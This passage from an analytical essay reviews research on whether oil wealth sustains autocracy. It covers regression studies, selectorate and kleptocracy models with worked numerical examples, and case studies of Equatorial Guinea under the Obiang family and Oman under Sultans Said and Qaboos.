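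Their other, more important objection is that oil money can't protect autocrats until it reaches the treasury. As late as 1949, only four countries produced more than $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies controlled most of the oil outside the West and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil or negotiated better contracts, while prices soared. According to an estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

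The table gives the yearly chance, in per cent, that a country became a democracy, at two thresholds of oil income per person.

| Period | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1980 oil made no noticeable difference. Afterwards countries with less than $500 of oil per person became democracies almost five times as often as the major producers. The gap was under three percentage points a year, but it adds up over time. If these yearly rates stayed constant, an autocracy without major oil income would have a 46 per cent chance of lasting the 22 years from 1981 to 2002 without becoming a democracy, compared with 85 per cent for a major producer.

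Andersen and Ross also let the effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's model change at some point between 1976 and 1990. When they placed the change in 1982 or later, the effect after that year was clearly negative, even with country fixed effects. Its size depends a good deal on the year they chose. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

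Oil explained at most 0.34 per cent of the variation in democracy within countries since 1945. Andersen and Ross estimate that the share might be about 4.5 per cent among the authoritarian oil producers after 1984. These small shares are compatible with the large gap in the table because countries rarely become democracies. Oil can remove most of the small yearly chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy and still explain little of the overall variation.

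It is less clear that nationalisation caused the change around 1980. The rate of transition to democracy hardly moved between the two periods for countries with more than $100 of oil per person, while it more than doubled for countries below that threshold. Oil-rich autocracies may have been just as resistant to democracy in 1960, when there was less pressure to resist. In the 1980s and 1990s dictatorships fell across Latin America, Eastern Europe and parts of Africa, and this may have been the first serious test of whether oil could keep a ruler in power. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation allowed oil states to withstand this wave, but they say they cannot prove it without better data. The major producers fit their account better, since their rate did fall, from 1.90 to 0.74 per cent.

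### Money that does not come from taxes

Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, argues that oil stabilises whatever regime receives it, democratic or autocratic, as would any other money that a government gets without taxing people.

His theory is that regimes fall because of conflicts over redistribution. The poor majority may overthrow a dictatorship that gives them too little, and the rich may support a coup against a democracy that taxes them too much. Revenue from outside the tax system reduces both dangers. A dictator can spend more on the poor without taking it from the rich, and a democracy can pay for public services while taxing the rich less.

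Morrison measured non-tax revenue as government spending minus tax revenue, so it includes foreign aid and borrowing as well as the income of state oil companies. Across 104 countries between 1973 and 2001, those with more non-tax revenue per person were less likely to change regime. He counted a change when a country moved by at least three points on Polity's original scale, which runs from −10 to 10, or completed a period of transition.

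In Morrison's model, a fall in non-tax revenue from the 90th to the 10th percentile makes a change of regime more than twice as likely in a dictatorship and almost thirteen times as likely in a democracy. That is an enormous fall, and the estimate for democracies isn't very stable. It dropped to about six times when Morrison allowed for the greater instability of regimes between democracy and dictatorship. A smaller fall, from the 75th percentile to the 50th, raised the risk by 30 per cent in dictatorships and 125 per cent in democracies.

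Morrison's argument would explain why oil did so little harm to democracy in Norway. But his measure, non-tax revenue, is only loosely related to oil. Its correlation with oil exports as a share of GDP is 0.18, and Nepal, which exports almost no oil, paid for 54 per cent of its spending with non-tax revenue. Stability could also bring in some of the revenue, because banks prefer to lend to governments they expect to last. Morrison used the previous year's revenue and controlled for each regime's age and how often the country had changed regimes, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

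Andersen and Ross cite other studies as evidence that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. So there is more support for the claim that oil sustains autocracies than for the claim that it affects democracies.

### How much depends on the Arabian Peninsula

In one check in 2001, Ross allowed for the possibility that the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula were undemocratic for reasons other than oil. The estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent, though it remained statistically significant. Much of the apparent worldwide pattern therefore came from one region.

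Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that if oil holds back democracy at all, it does so overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They suspect that even this result is partly an illusion, because they see the small principalities on the eastern shore as a case of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. A tiny monarchy without oil that a larger neighbour absorbed never appears in a dataset of sovereign states, so the tiny monarchies that do appear are mostly those with oil, and there is nothing similar to compare them with. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner found no evidence that oil holds back democracy.

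Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy before stalling, and some then became less democratic again. Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers with long-standing dictatorships, became democracies around 2000. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil helped new democracies in some regions to establish themselves. They attribute the differences between producers mainly to the institutions and political alliances behind each regime, which oil did not create on its own.

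Extra oil money may also matter less once a country already has plenty. Treisman (2010), in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, concludes that where an oil industry is well established, as in Russia, even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the type of regime. Ross's 2001 model similarly implied that an additional barrel harmed democracy more in countries with little oil than in countries with a lot. On this view, a boom in Russia or Saudi Arabia should not change the regime much, though the first discovery in a poor country might.

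Leaving out the Gulf states could remove the best evidence along with the bias. If oil protects autocrats, the effect should be easiest to see in states with a lot of oil and few people to share it with, and most of those states are in the Gulf. The argument about survivorship is also much more convincing for Qatar or Bahrain than for Saudi Arabia, which is far too large to have been an overlooked principality. And since the Gulf monarchies come closest to governing without taxpayers, an effect confined to them would still matter to the argument about AI.

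### What survival says about how people live

The safest conclusion is that from about 1980 until at least the early 2000s, countries with a lot of oil became democracies much less often than others. Oil probably contributed to this in some of them, but the evidence for a general effect in every region is weak.

Even this conclusion is more about whether autocracies survive than whether individual autocrats stay in power. If one general overthrows another, the country has not become a democracy, so the coup does not affect the table above. Morrison's measure counts such a coup only if it also shifts the country's Polity score far enough or involves a period of transition. A low rate of democratisation therefore doesn't show whether oil protects a ruler from coups by his own officers.

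Whether oil keeps an autocrat in power is a poor guide to how his subjects live. Ross's rentier and repression paths both leave the ruler in office, but on the first the government may buy support with jobs and clinics, while on the second it may build up its armed forces and train a special presidential guard, as the Republic of Congo's government did during the oil boom of the 1990s, according to a study that Ross cites. A dataset of regimes records both as autocracies that survived. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both fit that description, despite the wide gap in child deaths between them.

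An average effect can also hide opposite effects in different countries. If oil prolongs autocracy in five countries and helps democracy take hold in five others, the average could be close to zero even though oil matters in all ten.

Morrison's data on public spending bear more directly on how rulers treat their citizens. In 55 countries he classed as dictatorships, governments with more non-tax revenue per person spent more on health, education, housing and welfare. This counts against the idea that a ruler who doesn't need taxes will stop spending on his people. But when Morrison separated the sources of revenue, the lasting effect of income from state-owned companies, including state oil companies, was small and not statistically significant. He also could not rule out that all the sources had the same effect, so his data don't settle whether oil income raises social spending. Higher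 spending doesn't guarantee better services either, as shown by the Brazilian towns that reported spending their royalties on residents.

Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, argues that it is a mistake to look for one average effect of oil, because rents influence politics through many channels and a country's circumstances determine which ones matter. By 2017 he could find hardly anyone who still claimed that oil had the same effect everywhere. Researchers can add one or two conditions to a statistical model, such as the strength of institutions before the oil arrived. But the number of oil states is limited, so with several conditions each combination may include only one or two countries.

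Herb therefore recommends careful case studies. They are worse than large datasets at ruling out coincidence, since many things could have changed the course of one country's history. But they can establish whom a ruler feared, what he spent the money on and the order of events, none of which Polity scores record.

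## Narrow ruling circles and the case of Equatorial Guinea

Political scientists and economists have built models of rulers who leave most of their people poor and still keep power, sometimes for decades. These models can guide a case study of the kind Herb recommends. Equatorial Guinea seems to be the oil state that fits them best.

### The winning coalition

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) sort a country's residents by how much they matter to the ruler. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. In a directly elected presidency, the selectorate is roughly all adults, and the winning coalition is half of them. In a military junta, the coalition may be a small group of officers.

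The ruler spends some of his revenue on public goods, which benefit everyone, and some on private goods, which he gives only to the coalition. He keeps the rest. Giving each supporter $1,000 costs $50,000 if he has 50 supporters and $500 million if he has 500,000, whereas a clean water supply costs the same however many of its users support him. A ruler with a small coalition therefore buys loyalty with private favours, but has to rely more on public goods if the coalition is large.

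His spending must satisfy

*R* + *N* × *r* × *f*(*g*) ≥ *p* × *g* + *W* × *z*.

The left side is revenue. *R* is money that needs no work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. *N* is the number of taxpayers, *r* is the tax rate, and *f*(*g*) is what each taxpayer produces. The right side is the cost of *g* units of public goods at price *p*, plus private goods worth *z* for each of the *W* members of the coalition. Public goods appear on both sides because healthy and informed people produce more and so pay more tax.

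Supporters could in principle demand nearly everything the ruler has by threatening to back a rival. They usually settle for less, and the ruler can keep the rest, because a rival can offer them money today but can't credibly promise them a place in his coalition later. If the coalition has 50 members drawn from a selectorate of 5,000, a defector has about a one in a hundred chance of keeping a place once the new ruler has picked his favourites.

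A ruler would also like fewer supporters to pay. Six days after becoming president of Iraq in July 1979, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading officials together and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards led them out one by one, and the regime later executed 22 of them. The officials still in the room cheered once they realised they were safe.

### An illustration with 1,000 people

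In an invented example, a country has 1,000 people, and a clinic would cost 60 and be worth 0.1 to each person, or 100 in total. The ruler can build the clinic or divide the 60 equally among the *W* members of his coalition. They prefer the clinic only if 60/*W* is less than 0.1, so *W* must be more than 600.

Now suppose the clinic makes people more productive and brings in 30 in extra taxes. Its net cost falls to 30, so each of the ruler's supporters compares the clinic with a payment of 30/*W* and prefers the clinic if *W* is more than 300. A government that relies on oil revenue and doesn't tax its people doesn't collect the extra 30, so the threshold goes back up to 600.

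| Coalition size | Payment to each supporter instead of a clinic, no tax return | Payment with a tax return of 30 | Does the ruler build the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.15 | No |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Only with the tax return |
| 700 | 0.086 | 0.043 | Yes |

The country as a whole gains 40 from the clinic even without the tax return, so every refusal to build it is a waste. But losing the tax return changes the decision only for coalitions of between 300 and 600 people. A ruler with ten supporters won't build the clinic in either case. He would build it only if it brought in more than 59 in taxes, so it would have to pay for almost all of itself, like the road in the earlier tax example. In a very narrow dictatorship, therefore, a need for taxes protects people only when helping them costs the treasury almost nothing.

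The example also assumes that oil replaces taxes. In the full model, more oil money reduces what the treasury gains from a healthier population only if the ruler lets the tax rate fall. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect oil to leave public goods unchanged as long as nobody threatens a revolt.

### Revolts and what the tests measure

A threat of revolt matters because certain public goods, such as a free press and the right to assemble, also help people organise against the government. A threatened ruler can provide more public goods, so that fewer people want to revolt, or take away these freedoms, so that a revolt is likely to fail. Taking them away also damages the economy, which reduces a ruler's income much less if it comes from oil than if it comes from taxes. Oil also makes revolt more attractive, since ordinary people get little of the money under a narrow regime and would get much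 more under a democracy.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where coalitions were smallest and unrest was growing, extra oil exports worth 10 per cent of GDP were associated with a fall, five years later, of about a fifth of a standard deviation in what they call core public goods. Oil made no difference where coalitions were largest.

Their index of core public goods combines civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether the government reports its tax revenue. The result supports the claim that oil helps narrow regimes to restrict freedom, but it doesn't show that oil leads them to neglect people's health or education, because the index includes neither.

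*Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, follows individual rulers, so it also captures coups by one autocrat against another. For rulers with the smallest coalitions, the risk of losing office after five years was less than a sixth of the risk in the first month. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP cut their risk by around half. The same amount of oil cut it by about 20 per cent, but this estimate was no longer statistically significant once the model included foreign aid. None of this money helped rulers with large coalitions stay in office.

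### Kleptocracy by divide and rule

A ruler may have so few real supporters that it is hard to see why everyone else puts up with him. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) offers an explanation of why people tolerate kleptocrats, rulers who run the state to enrich themselves.

Their model has two groups of producers, who might be farmers in different regions. The ruler collects taxes, resource rents and foreign aid. He can tax the groups at different rates and pay one without paying the other. Neither group can remove him alone. If both agree to remove him, the country becomes a democracy for good, nobody pays tax, and the groups share the resource rents equally. The aid stops. In each period, events go as follows:

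1. The ruler announces taxes and payments.
2. Either group can propose to remove him.
3. Before the other group answers, he makes it a new offer. He taxes the group that proposed his removal at the rate that brings in the most revenue, and offers the proceeds to the other group along with all the rents and aid. He also stops taxing that group for the time being.
4. If it accepts, he stays in power and goes back to exploiting both groups in the next period.

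Each group knows that the other would take the bribe, so neither makes a proposal. The ruler never has to pay the bribe, and he can rob both groups year after year even though they would be better off without him.

Oil helps the ruler only if the groups are impatient. Suppose resource rents are $100 million per period and there are no taxes or aid. The ruler can offer one group the whole $100 million now. Under democracy the group would get $50 million in every period, which is worth 50/(1 − *β*) million today, where *β* is the value it puts on a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. If *β* is 0.4, democracy is worth about $83 million and the group takes the bribe. If *β* is 0.6, democracy is worth $125 million and the group refuses. The bribe and democracy are worth the same when *β* is 0.5. Above that, more oil weakens the ruler's position because it makes overthrowing him more rewarding.

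Acemoglu and colleagues think a *β* below one half is plausible because a period in the model is longer than a year. If a period lasts ten years, a *β* of one half means discounting the future by about 7 per cent a year, which isn't extreme. But the group would then have to trust a known thief to keep paying the bribe for ten years, and Acemoglu and colleagues simply assume that he pays.

Foreign aid works like oil but without oil's drawback for the ruler, because the model assumes that a democracy wouldn't receive it. A rich and productive group limits what the ruler can take because it is hard to buy off. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that cattle owners did this in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius. They admit that the prediction might reverse if the ruler could choose which group to bribe, since he would pick the cheaper one.

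Their main example is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1965 to 1997. In the 1970s, 15 to 20 per cent of the state's operating budget went directly to him. He moved officials around constantly so that none could build a following. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, for example, was his foreign minister, then a prisoner under sentence of death, then prime minister, then an exile who wrote a book against him, and finally his ambassador in Washington. Mobutu also kept his army weak because he didn't trust it, and called on Belgian and French troops when he needed capable soldiers.

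Rafael Trujillo, their other example, ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961 with similar methods. Members of its congress had to sign undated resignations on taking office, and Trujillo filled in the date when he wanted to remove them. His family's fortune grew to about the size of the country's annual GDP. But the Dominican Republic had no oil or other large mineral wealth, and it received little aid. A kleptocrat can evidently rule without rents if the country is poor and no other group is strong enough to challenge him.

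A ruler may even have the sincere support of people he robs. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padro i Miquel, 2006) describes a ruler whose ethnic group backs him because its members fear what would happen to them if another group took over.

### The Obiang family and the oil money

Equatorial Guinea became independent from Spain in 1968. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, ran one of the most violent dictatorships in Africa until his nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in 1979 and had him executed. Large-scale oil production began in the mid-1990s.

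The clearest account of who controlled the money comes from a United States Senate subcommittee that investigated Riggs Bank in Washington. It reported in 2004 that Equatorial Guinea, its officials and their families had more than 60 accounts at the bank, with balances and loans approaching $700 million. American oil companies paid into one of these accounts. Withdrawals from it required two signatures, the president's and that of either his son, who was minister of mines, or his nephew, who was in charge of the treasury.

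Another son, Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, was minister of agriculture and forestry and later became vice-president. The US Department of Justice accused him of amassing more than $300 million in assets on an official salary of less than $100,000 a year. In 2014 he settled the case and gave up a mansion in Malibu, a Ferrari and part of a collection of Michael Jackson memorabilia. The department announced in 2021 that it would spend $26.6 million of the proceeds on Covid vaccines and medicines for Equatorial Guinea.

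A Paris court convicted him in 2017 of laundering stolen public money, gave him a three-year suspended sentence and ordered the confiscation of his property in France, including a mansion on the Avenue Foch. Equatorial Guinea argued that the mansion was part of its embassy, but the International Court of Justice rejected this in 2020. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2021. These cases provide far more evidence of what the family bought abroad than of how it shared money among supporters at home, which is the evidence needed to assess the coalition model.

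Obiang has filled senior posts in the government and the security forces with relatives and members of his clan. Like Mobutu, he has also relied on foreigners. Moroccan soldiers guarded him after the 1979 coup, and in November 2024 Reuters reported that Russia had sent up to 200 military instructors to protect the presidency. Foreign guards have no relatives among the protesters they might be ordered to suppress, and no prospect of becoming president themselves. Oil revenue pays for this protection, but it also gives rivals more reason to seize the presidency. In 2004 a group of mercenaries led by Simon Mann, a former British officer, planned to overthrow Obiang, but Zimbabwean authorities arrested most of them on the way.

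### Roads before clinics

In its 2017 report *Manna from Heaven?*, Human Rights Watch found that only 2 to 3 per cent of government spending went to health and education in 2008 and 2011, the years for which it had figures. Around 80 per cent went to large construction projects. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update*, summarising World Bank research, reports that the country's produced capital, which includes buildings, roads and machinery, increased a hundredfold between 1995 and 2020.

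Obiang's government therefore did spend on the country, but mostly on construction. The coalition model suggests that this is because a ruler can use building contracts to reward the few people whose support he needs, even though the roads themselves are public goods. Human Rights Watch found that officials and members of the president's family had stakes in companies that won such contracts. Teachers' salaries are much less useful for rewarding supporters because the money goes to thousands of people whose support the ruler doesn't need.

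Child mortality in 2010 was very high for a country with this much money. The later figures are bad but more mixed. In 2024 an estimated 57 per cent of the population lived on less than $6.85 a day, a poverty line for upper-middle-income countries. That line is about three times as high as the one Drago and Laine use for the Congo, so the 57 per cent includes many people who are poor but not destitute.

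According to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* (2025), a child born in the country today can expect to be about 50 per cent as productive as they would be with full schooling and health care, compared with an average of 56 per cent in upper-middle-income countries. Literacy is above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Average schooling rose from 5.9 years in 2019 to about 8 in 2022, though part of the rise probably comes from a change in the data, because the education of a whole adult population can't improve that fast. Equatorial Guinea trails other countries at its income level, but on some of these measures by less than the stories about mansions might suggest.

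### When the oil runs down

The boom is long over. According to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the economy shrank in seven of the nine years before the report. In 2024 the government collected revenue worth 17.9 per cent of GDP, and about four-fifths of it (14.5 per cent of GDP) still came from oil and gas. Oil and gas revenue was about $1,100 per person, based on the population of 1.68 million given on the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea* page. The World Bank puts social spending in the same year at 1.9 per cent of GDP, or roughly $145 per person, down from 2.3 per cent of GDP the year before.

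The IMF's *Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026) estimates that Equatorial Guinea's GDP fell by another 6.4 per cent in 2025, as ageing wells needed longer repairs and oil and gas output dropped by 16.8 per cent. The economy is now smaller than it was in 2005, and even the economy outside oil and gas is only about as large as it was in 2011. The IMF expects the economy to keep shrinking slightly until 2030, and blames the lack of other industries partly on many years of low investment in education, health and social protection.

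Oil eventually runs out, which Drago and Laine see as a reason for its owners to develop other industries. Equatorial Guinea's rulers had that reason for about thirty years but did very little to develop any. This may be because running out of oil matters less to a family that can move its wealth abroad, or that might lose power long before then.

In theory, the decline should now give the government a stronger interest in its taxpayers. It has changed its tax law to cover more people and businesses and improved collection, but the IMF projected in 2025 that revenue from sources other than oil and gas would rise only from 3.4 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 3.7 per cent in 2026. At that level, a healthier workforce would still add very little to government revenue.

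The government's dealings with the IMF show more clearly whose interests come first. The government hoped to qualify for a loan later, so it agreed to a programme that the IMF monitors without lending money. It made large budget cuts and met nearly all the numerical targets. But it refused to publish senior officials' assets, although it had repeatedly promised to do so and its 2021 anticorruption law requires it. Officials told the IMF they could not reach a political consensus. The IMF accepted a report on payments in the oil and gas sector instead, and work on that report had begun by the end of 2025.

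This is what one would expect from a ruler who can impose cuts on the public but can't risk embarrassing his inner circle. But the government also postponed an increase in fuel prices to limit the harm to households and, according to the IMF (2026) press release on the programme, abolished fares on public school buses. Free bus rides are a small concession, but a government that didn't care at all about public discontent would have no reason to make it.

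### Why the models predict too much neglect

Equatorial Guinea matches most of what the models predict about a small ruling circle, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of oil. Macías neglected and terrorised the country before there was any oil money, and his circle was just as narrow. In the clinic example, a ruler with ten supporters refuses to build the clinic whether or not he needs taxes. Oil made the Obiangs much richer and probably safer, but it is hard to argue that they would have built a welfare state without it.

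The bigger difficulty is that other oil autocracies with small ruling circles do look after their citizens. Kuwait's greater wealth might explain its clinics, but Oman looked after its citizens with about the same rents per head as Equatorial Guinea.

The Sultan of Oman may have a larger winning coalition than Obiang, but if the clinics are the only evidence for that, using it to explain them is circular. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's index of coalition size isn't much help. It awards points for a civilian government, open recruitment to the top job, competitive parties, and a chief executive who neither inherited the post nor won it in a rigged, unopposed election. Hereditary monarchies and dictatorships with rigged, unopposed elections both miss at least two of the four. A better measure would have to identify who could bring the ruler down, without using how he treats them as evidence.

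The models also leave out some of a ruler's options. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's formal model has a single public good, which makes people healthier and better informed and also helps them to organise. They acknowledge that real governments provide many public goods and that public health does little to help a mass movement. A ruler with oil money could therefore open clinics while banning newspapers and meetings. That combination looks much like the Gulf, but the model cannot represent it with only one public good. Acemoglu and colleagues' model has no clinics or schools, only taxes and cash payments. It also assumes that each group already acts as one, whereas in most dictatorships getting organised is the hardest part of opposition.

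In a later test of the coalition theory, Smith (2023) estimates separately the danger a ruler faces from the masses and from elites, and finds that how institutions change depends on which danger is greater. The same distinction might explain why rulers spend oil money differently. The people who have come closest to removing a president of Equatorial Guinea were a nephew who commanded troops and succeeded, and a planeload of mercenaries who failed. Spending on public services such as clinics would not have appeased any of them.

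## Organised threats from below and the case of Oman

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) argues that oil-rich rulers provide broad welfare when they are threatened by a centre-seeking movement, meaning an organised mass movement that wants to take over the central government. Eibl and Hertog reason that public services might protect a ruler from a mass movement, though they can't stop a palace coup. Oil revenue lets a ruler under this threat pay for both soldiers and schools. Without such a threat, they expect rulers to keep most of the money for themselves and a small circle.

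Their opening example compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource rents per head between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell by 94 per cent, from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell by 59 per cent, from 263 to 109, which was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

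Oman and Equatorial Guinea are not closely matched, because the figures for rents start in 1995 and those for deaths in 1971. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea produced little before the mid-1990s, so Oman had over 25 more years to spend oil money on clinics. That must explain part of the gap in 2010, though by then Equatorial Guinea had been collecting large rents for about fifteen years.

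### When it pays a ruler to share

As in the models of kleptocracy, Eibl and Hertog assume that an oil-rich ruler ordinarily gains little from having healthy and educated citizens. But a mass movement gives him a reason to spend on them, since people may be less likely to join it if he provides schools and clinics. He could offer them a parliament instead, but welfare leaves him in control of policy.

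Not every threat has this effect. If members of the elite plot against the ruler, he can share rents with them and ignore everyone else. An unorganised riot may be over before he has to change anything. Separatists want to govern themselves, so better national schools don't meet their main demand, and governments often respond by withdrawing services from the rebellious region. A centre-seeking movement, by contrast, claims it would run the country better, which pressures the ruler to show that his own government can help people.

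A ruler without oil may face the same pressure but lack the money. To build schools he has to tax the rich or spend less on the army, and either can be dangerous during a revolt.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A ruler collects 100 in rent and faces a 30 per cent chance of overthrow, after which he gets nothing. His expected income is

(*R* − *c*) × (1 − *p*),

where *R* is the rent, *c* is what he spends on staying in power and *p* is the chance of overthrow. Doing nothing is worth 100 × 0.70 = 70. Welfare costs 20 and cuts the chance of overthrow to 5 per cent, so it is worth 80 × 0.95 = 76. Repression costs 10 and cuts the chance only to 25 per cent, so it is worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5. A purely selfish ruler therefore chooses welfare.

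The amount of rent also matters. In the table below, the rent varies while the costs stay the same. The ruler can also combine welfare with repression, which costs 30 and cuts the chance of overthrow to 1 per cent.

| Rent | Do nothing | Repression | Welfare | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 22.5 | 19 | 9.9 | Do nothing |
| 100 | 70 | 67.5 | 76 | 69.3 | Welfare |
| 400 | 280 | 292.5 | 361 | 366.3 | Both |

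With a rent of 40, welfare would cost the ruler half his income, so he accepts the risk instead. With a rent of 400, he can easily afford both welfare and repression, and he has so much to lose that even a small reduction in risk is worth paying for.

These choices depend on the type of threat and on how well repression works. If the danger is a palace coup, welfare leaves the chance of overthrow at 30 per cent and is worth only 56 to a ruler who collects 100. If repression could cut the chance of overthrow to 15 per cent, it would be worth 76.5, slightly more than welfare.

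The ruler also has to judge the danger correctly. If he believes that schools produce rebels and would raise his chance of being overthrown to 35 per cent, he will value welfare at only 52.

### Oman under two sultans

Said bin Taimur, who ruled Oman from 1932 to 1970, believed that schools produced rebels. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. He was also determined to stay out of debt, and he usually stalled the few health and education projects he had begun. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education, according to a history of the period cited by Eibl and Hertog. By 1970 the country had one hospital, three primary schools and ten kilometres of paved road, according to *‘Without Sultan Qaboos, We Would Be Yemen’* (Phillips and Hunt, 2017).

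In 1965 leftists and nationalists started a revolt in Dhofar, the southern region of Oman. In 1968 the movement became openly Marxist and extended its aims to all of Oman and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Its main grievance was that Oman remained poor while the country's oil revenue grew and living standards rose elsewhere in the Gulf. Hunger, oppression and the promise of progress mattered more to ordinary members than Marxism did.

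Another leftist group began organising young people across the rest of the country in 1969. That December, the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971 and complained that he refused to provide hospitals and schools. The Dhofar rebels seemed to be winning by the first half of 1970. The newer group then attacked the armed forces outside Dhofar, and on 23 July Said's son Qaboos replaced him in a palace coup.

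Within days, Qaboos decided to provide schools, health facilities and water. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971, still only 92 per cent of revenue, and rose another 70 per cent in 1972. The number of schools grew from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and clinics from 13 to 29. Enrolment rose from 750 pupils in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. No government can train that many teachers in six months, so children were probably learning less than the early enrolment figures suggest.

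Qaboos did not cut the army to pay for this. By 1975 the government was spending more than 500 million rials, 45 per cent of it on defence and security. That was a much smaller share than in his father's 1968 budget, but it came to at least 225 million rials, more than ten times the whole government's spending before the increase of 1970–71.

Qaboos also offered the rebels good terms, including cash for surrendering their weapons. Phillips and Hunt describe a special department that built schools, hospitals, housing and roads in Dhofar. As early as 1970, a British dispatch reported that the beginnings of civilian government were winning Dhofaris back and dividing the rebels. Qaboos had defeated the revolt by 1976.

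Those events fit the theory well, but Oman's development had other causes. Phillips and Hunt emphasise the oil crisis of 1973, after which the country's oil revenue nearly quadrupled. In 1974 Qaboos bought a majority stake in the national oil company. Under his father the state had received half the profits, but its total take eventually rose to nearly 90 per cent. This money let him keep expanding public services, though it can't explain why he began three years before the windfall.

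Oman also needed educated people to run its new schools and ministries. Many came from Omani families that had fled Zanzibar, an island off East Africa, during and after its 1964 revolution. Qaboos invited them to settle in Oman, and they filled many of the middle ranks of the civil service. Equatorial Guinea's first president had killed or driven out many of the country's educated people, so even a ruler who feared revolt enough to want clinics would have had fewer people to run them.

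Researchers also disagree about whether the Dhofar rebels were secessionists. Phillips and Hunt say they were, which would make Oman a case of the type of threat that supposedly doesn't lead to welfare. In reply, Eibl and Hertog can point to the movement's wider aims after 1968 and to the second group's attacks elsewhere. But much of the government's effort went to Dhofar itself, and it seems to have worked there. Regional rebels may be easier to win over than the theory implies, at least when poverty is one of their main complaints.

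### Britain and other foreign patrons

Said's refusal to spend oil revenue on his people is the hardest fact for the theory to explain, because he faced the same rebels and that revenue was growing. Policy changed only when he was removed from power.

According to Phillips and Hunt, British military and intelligence personnel carried out almost the entire coup. The only Omani to fire a shot was Said, in self-defence. Qaboos could not have organised the coup himself, and he had apparently never set foot in Muscat, the capital. An LSE (2020) blog post adds that one of Qaboos's classmates from Sandhurst, the British military academy, supported the coup and that British officers commanded the sultan's forces during the war.

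Britain had its own reasons for wanting a more popular ruler in Oman. In 1968 it announced that it would withdraw from the Gulf, and by 1970 a Marxist government ruled South Yemen, which borders Dhofar. British officials feared the same outcome in Oman. The decision to use welfare against the revolt may therefore have come partly from Britain. If so, the case doesn't show that a frightened autocrat becomes generous of his own accord.

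Eibl and Hertog answer that Qaboos repeatedly asked for development projects himself, including after Oman ended its protectorate treaty with Britain in 1971. Their evidence comes mostly from confidential reports by British diplomats, who had supported his rise to power and so might have been inclined to praise him. But they had complained freely about his father's refusal to build schools, and Eibl and Hertog think they would have complained about Qaboos too if he had resisted. *The Dhofar War 1965*, which draws on interviews in both countries, similarly concludes that both sultans had some negotiable autonomy from Britain.

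Iran also sent military help, but only from late 1972, after Qaboos had made his main welfare decisions. Iranian support may have saved him money later, though his oil revenue was growing so fast that he could probably have paid for schools without Iran's help.

Foreign support can also make a ruler less generous. A patron that supplies reliable guards reduces the ruler's need for support at home, so he may choose repression and leave the population poor. Equatorial Guinea's president had foreign guards, whereas Qaboos had British advisers who thought neglect would lead to revolution. The effect of foreign support therefore depends on what the patron wants and whether it thinks the people pose a danger.

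Eibl and Hertog report that other Arabian oil monarchies also expanded welfare after waves of opposition, including some that had no colonial power or palace coup. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Faisal announced social and political reforms in 1962, while Arab nationalists were threatening monarchies across the region, but he delivered only the social ones. In Abu Dhabi, Zayed replaced his tight-fisted brother in 1966 with British support and began spending quickly.

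Bahrain is an exception to the happy ending. Its rulers also expanded schooling, health care and housing, but unrest kept returning.

### Threatened and unthreatened states

All the Arabian oil states faced such movements sooner or later, so their histories do not show what would have happened without one. Eibl and Hertog therefore compared countries around the world, using data from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 of oil rents per person a year, and as threatened once experts rated a mass movement outside normal electoral politics as a substantial danger to the regime. These ratings came from the Varieties of Democracy dataset. Eibl and Hertog classified leftist, rightist and religious movements as centre-seeking, and put separatist movements in their own category.

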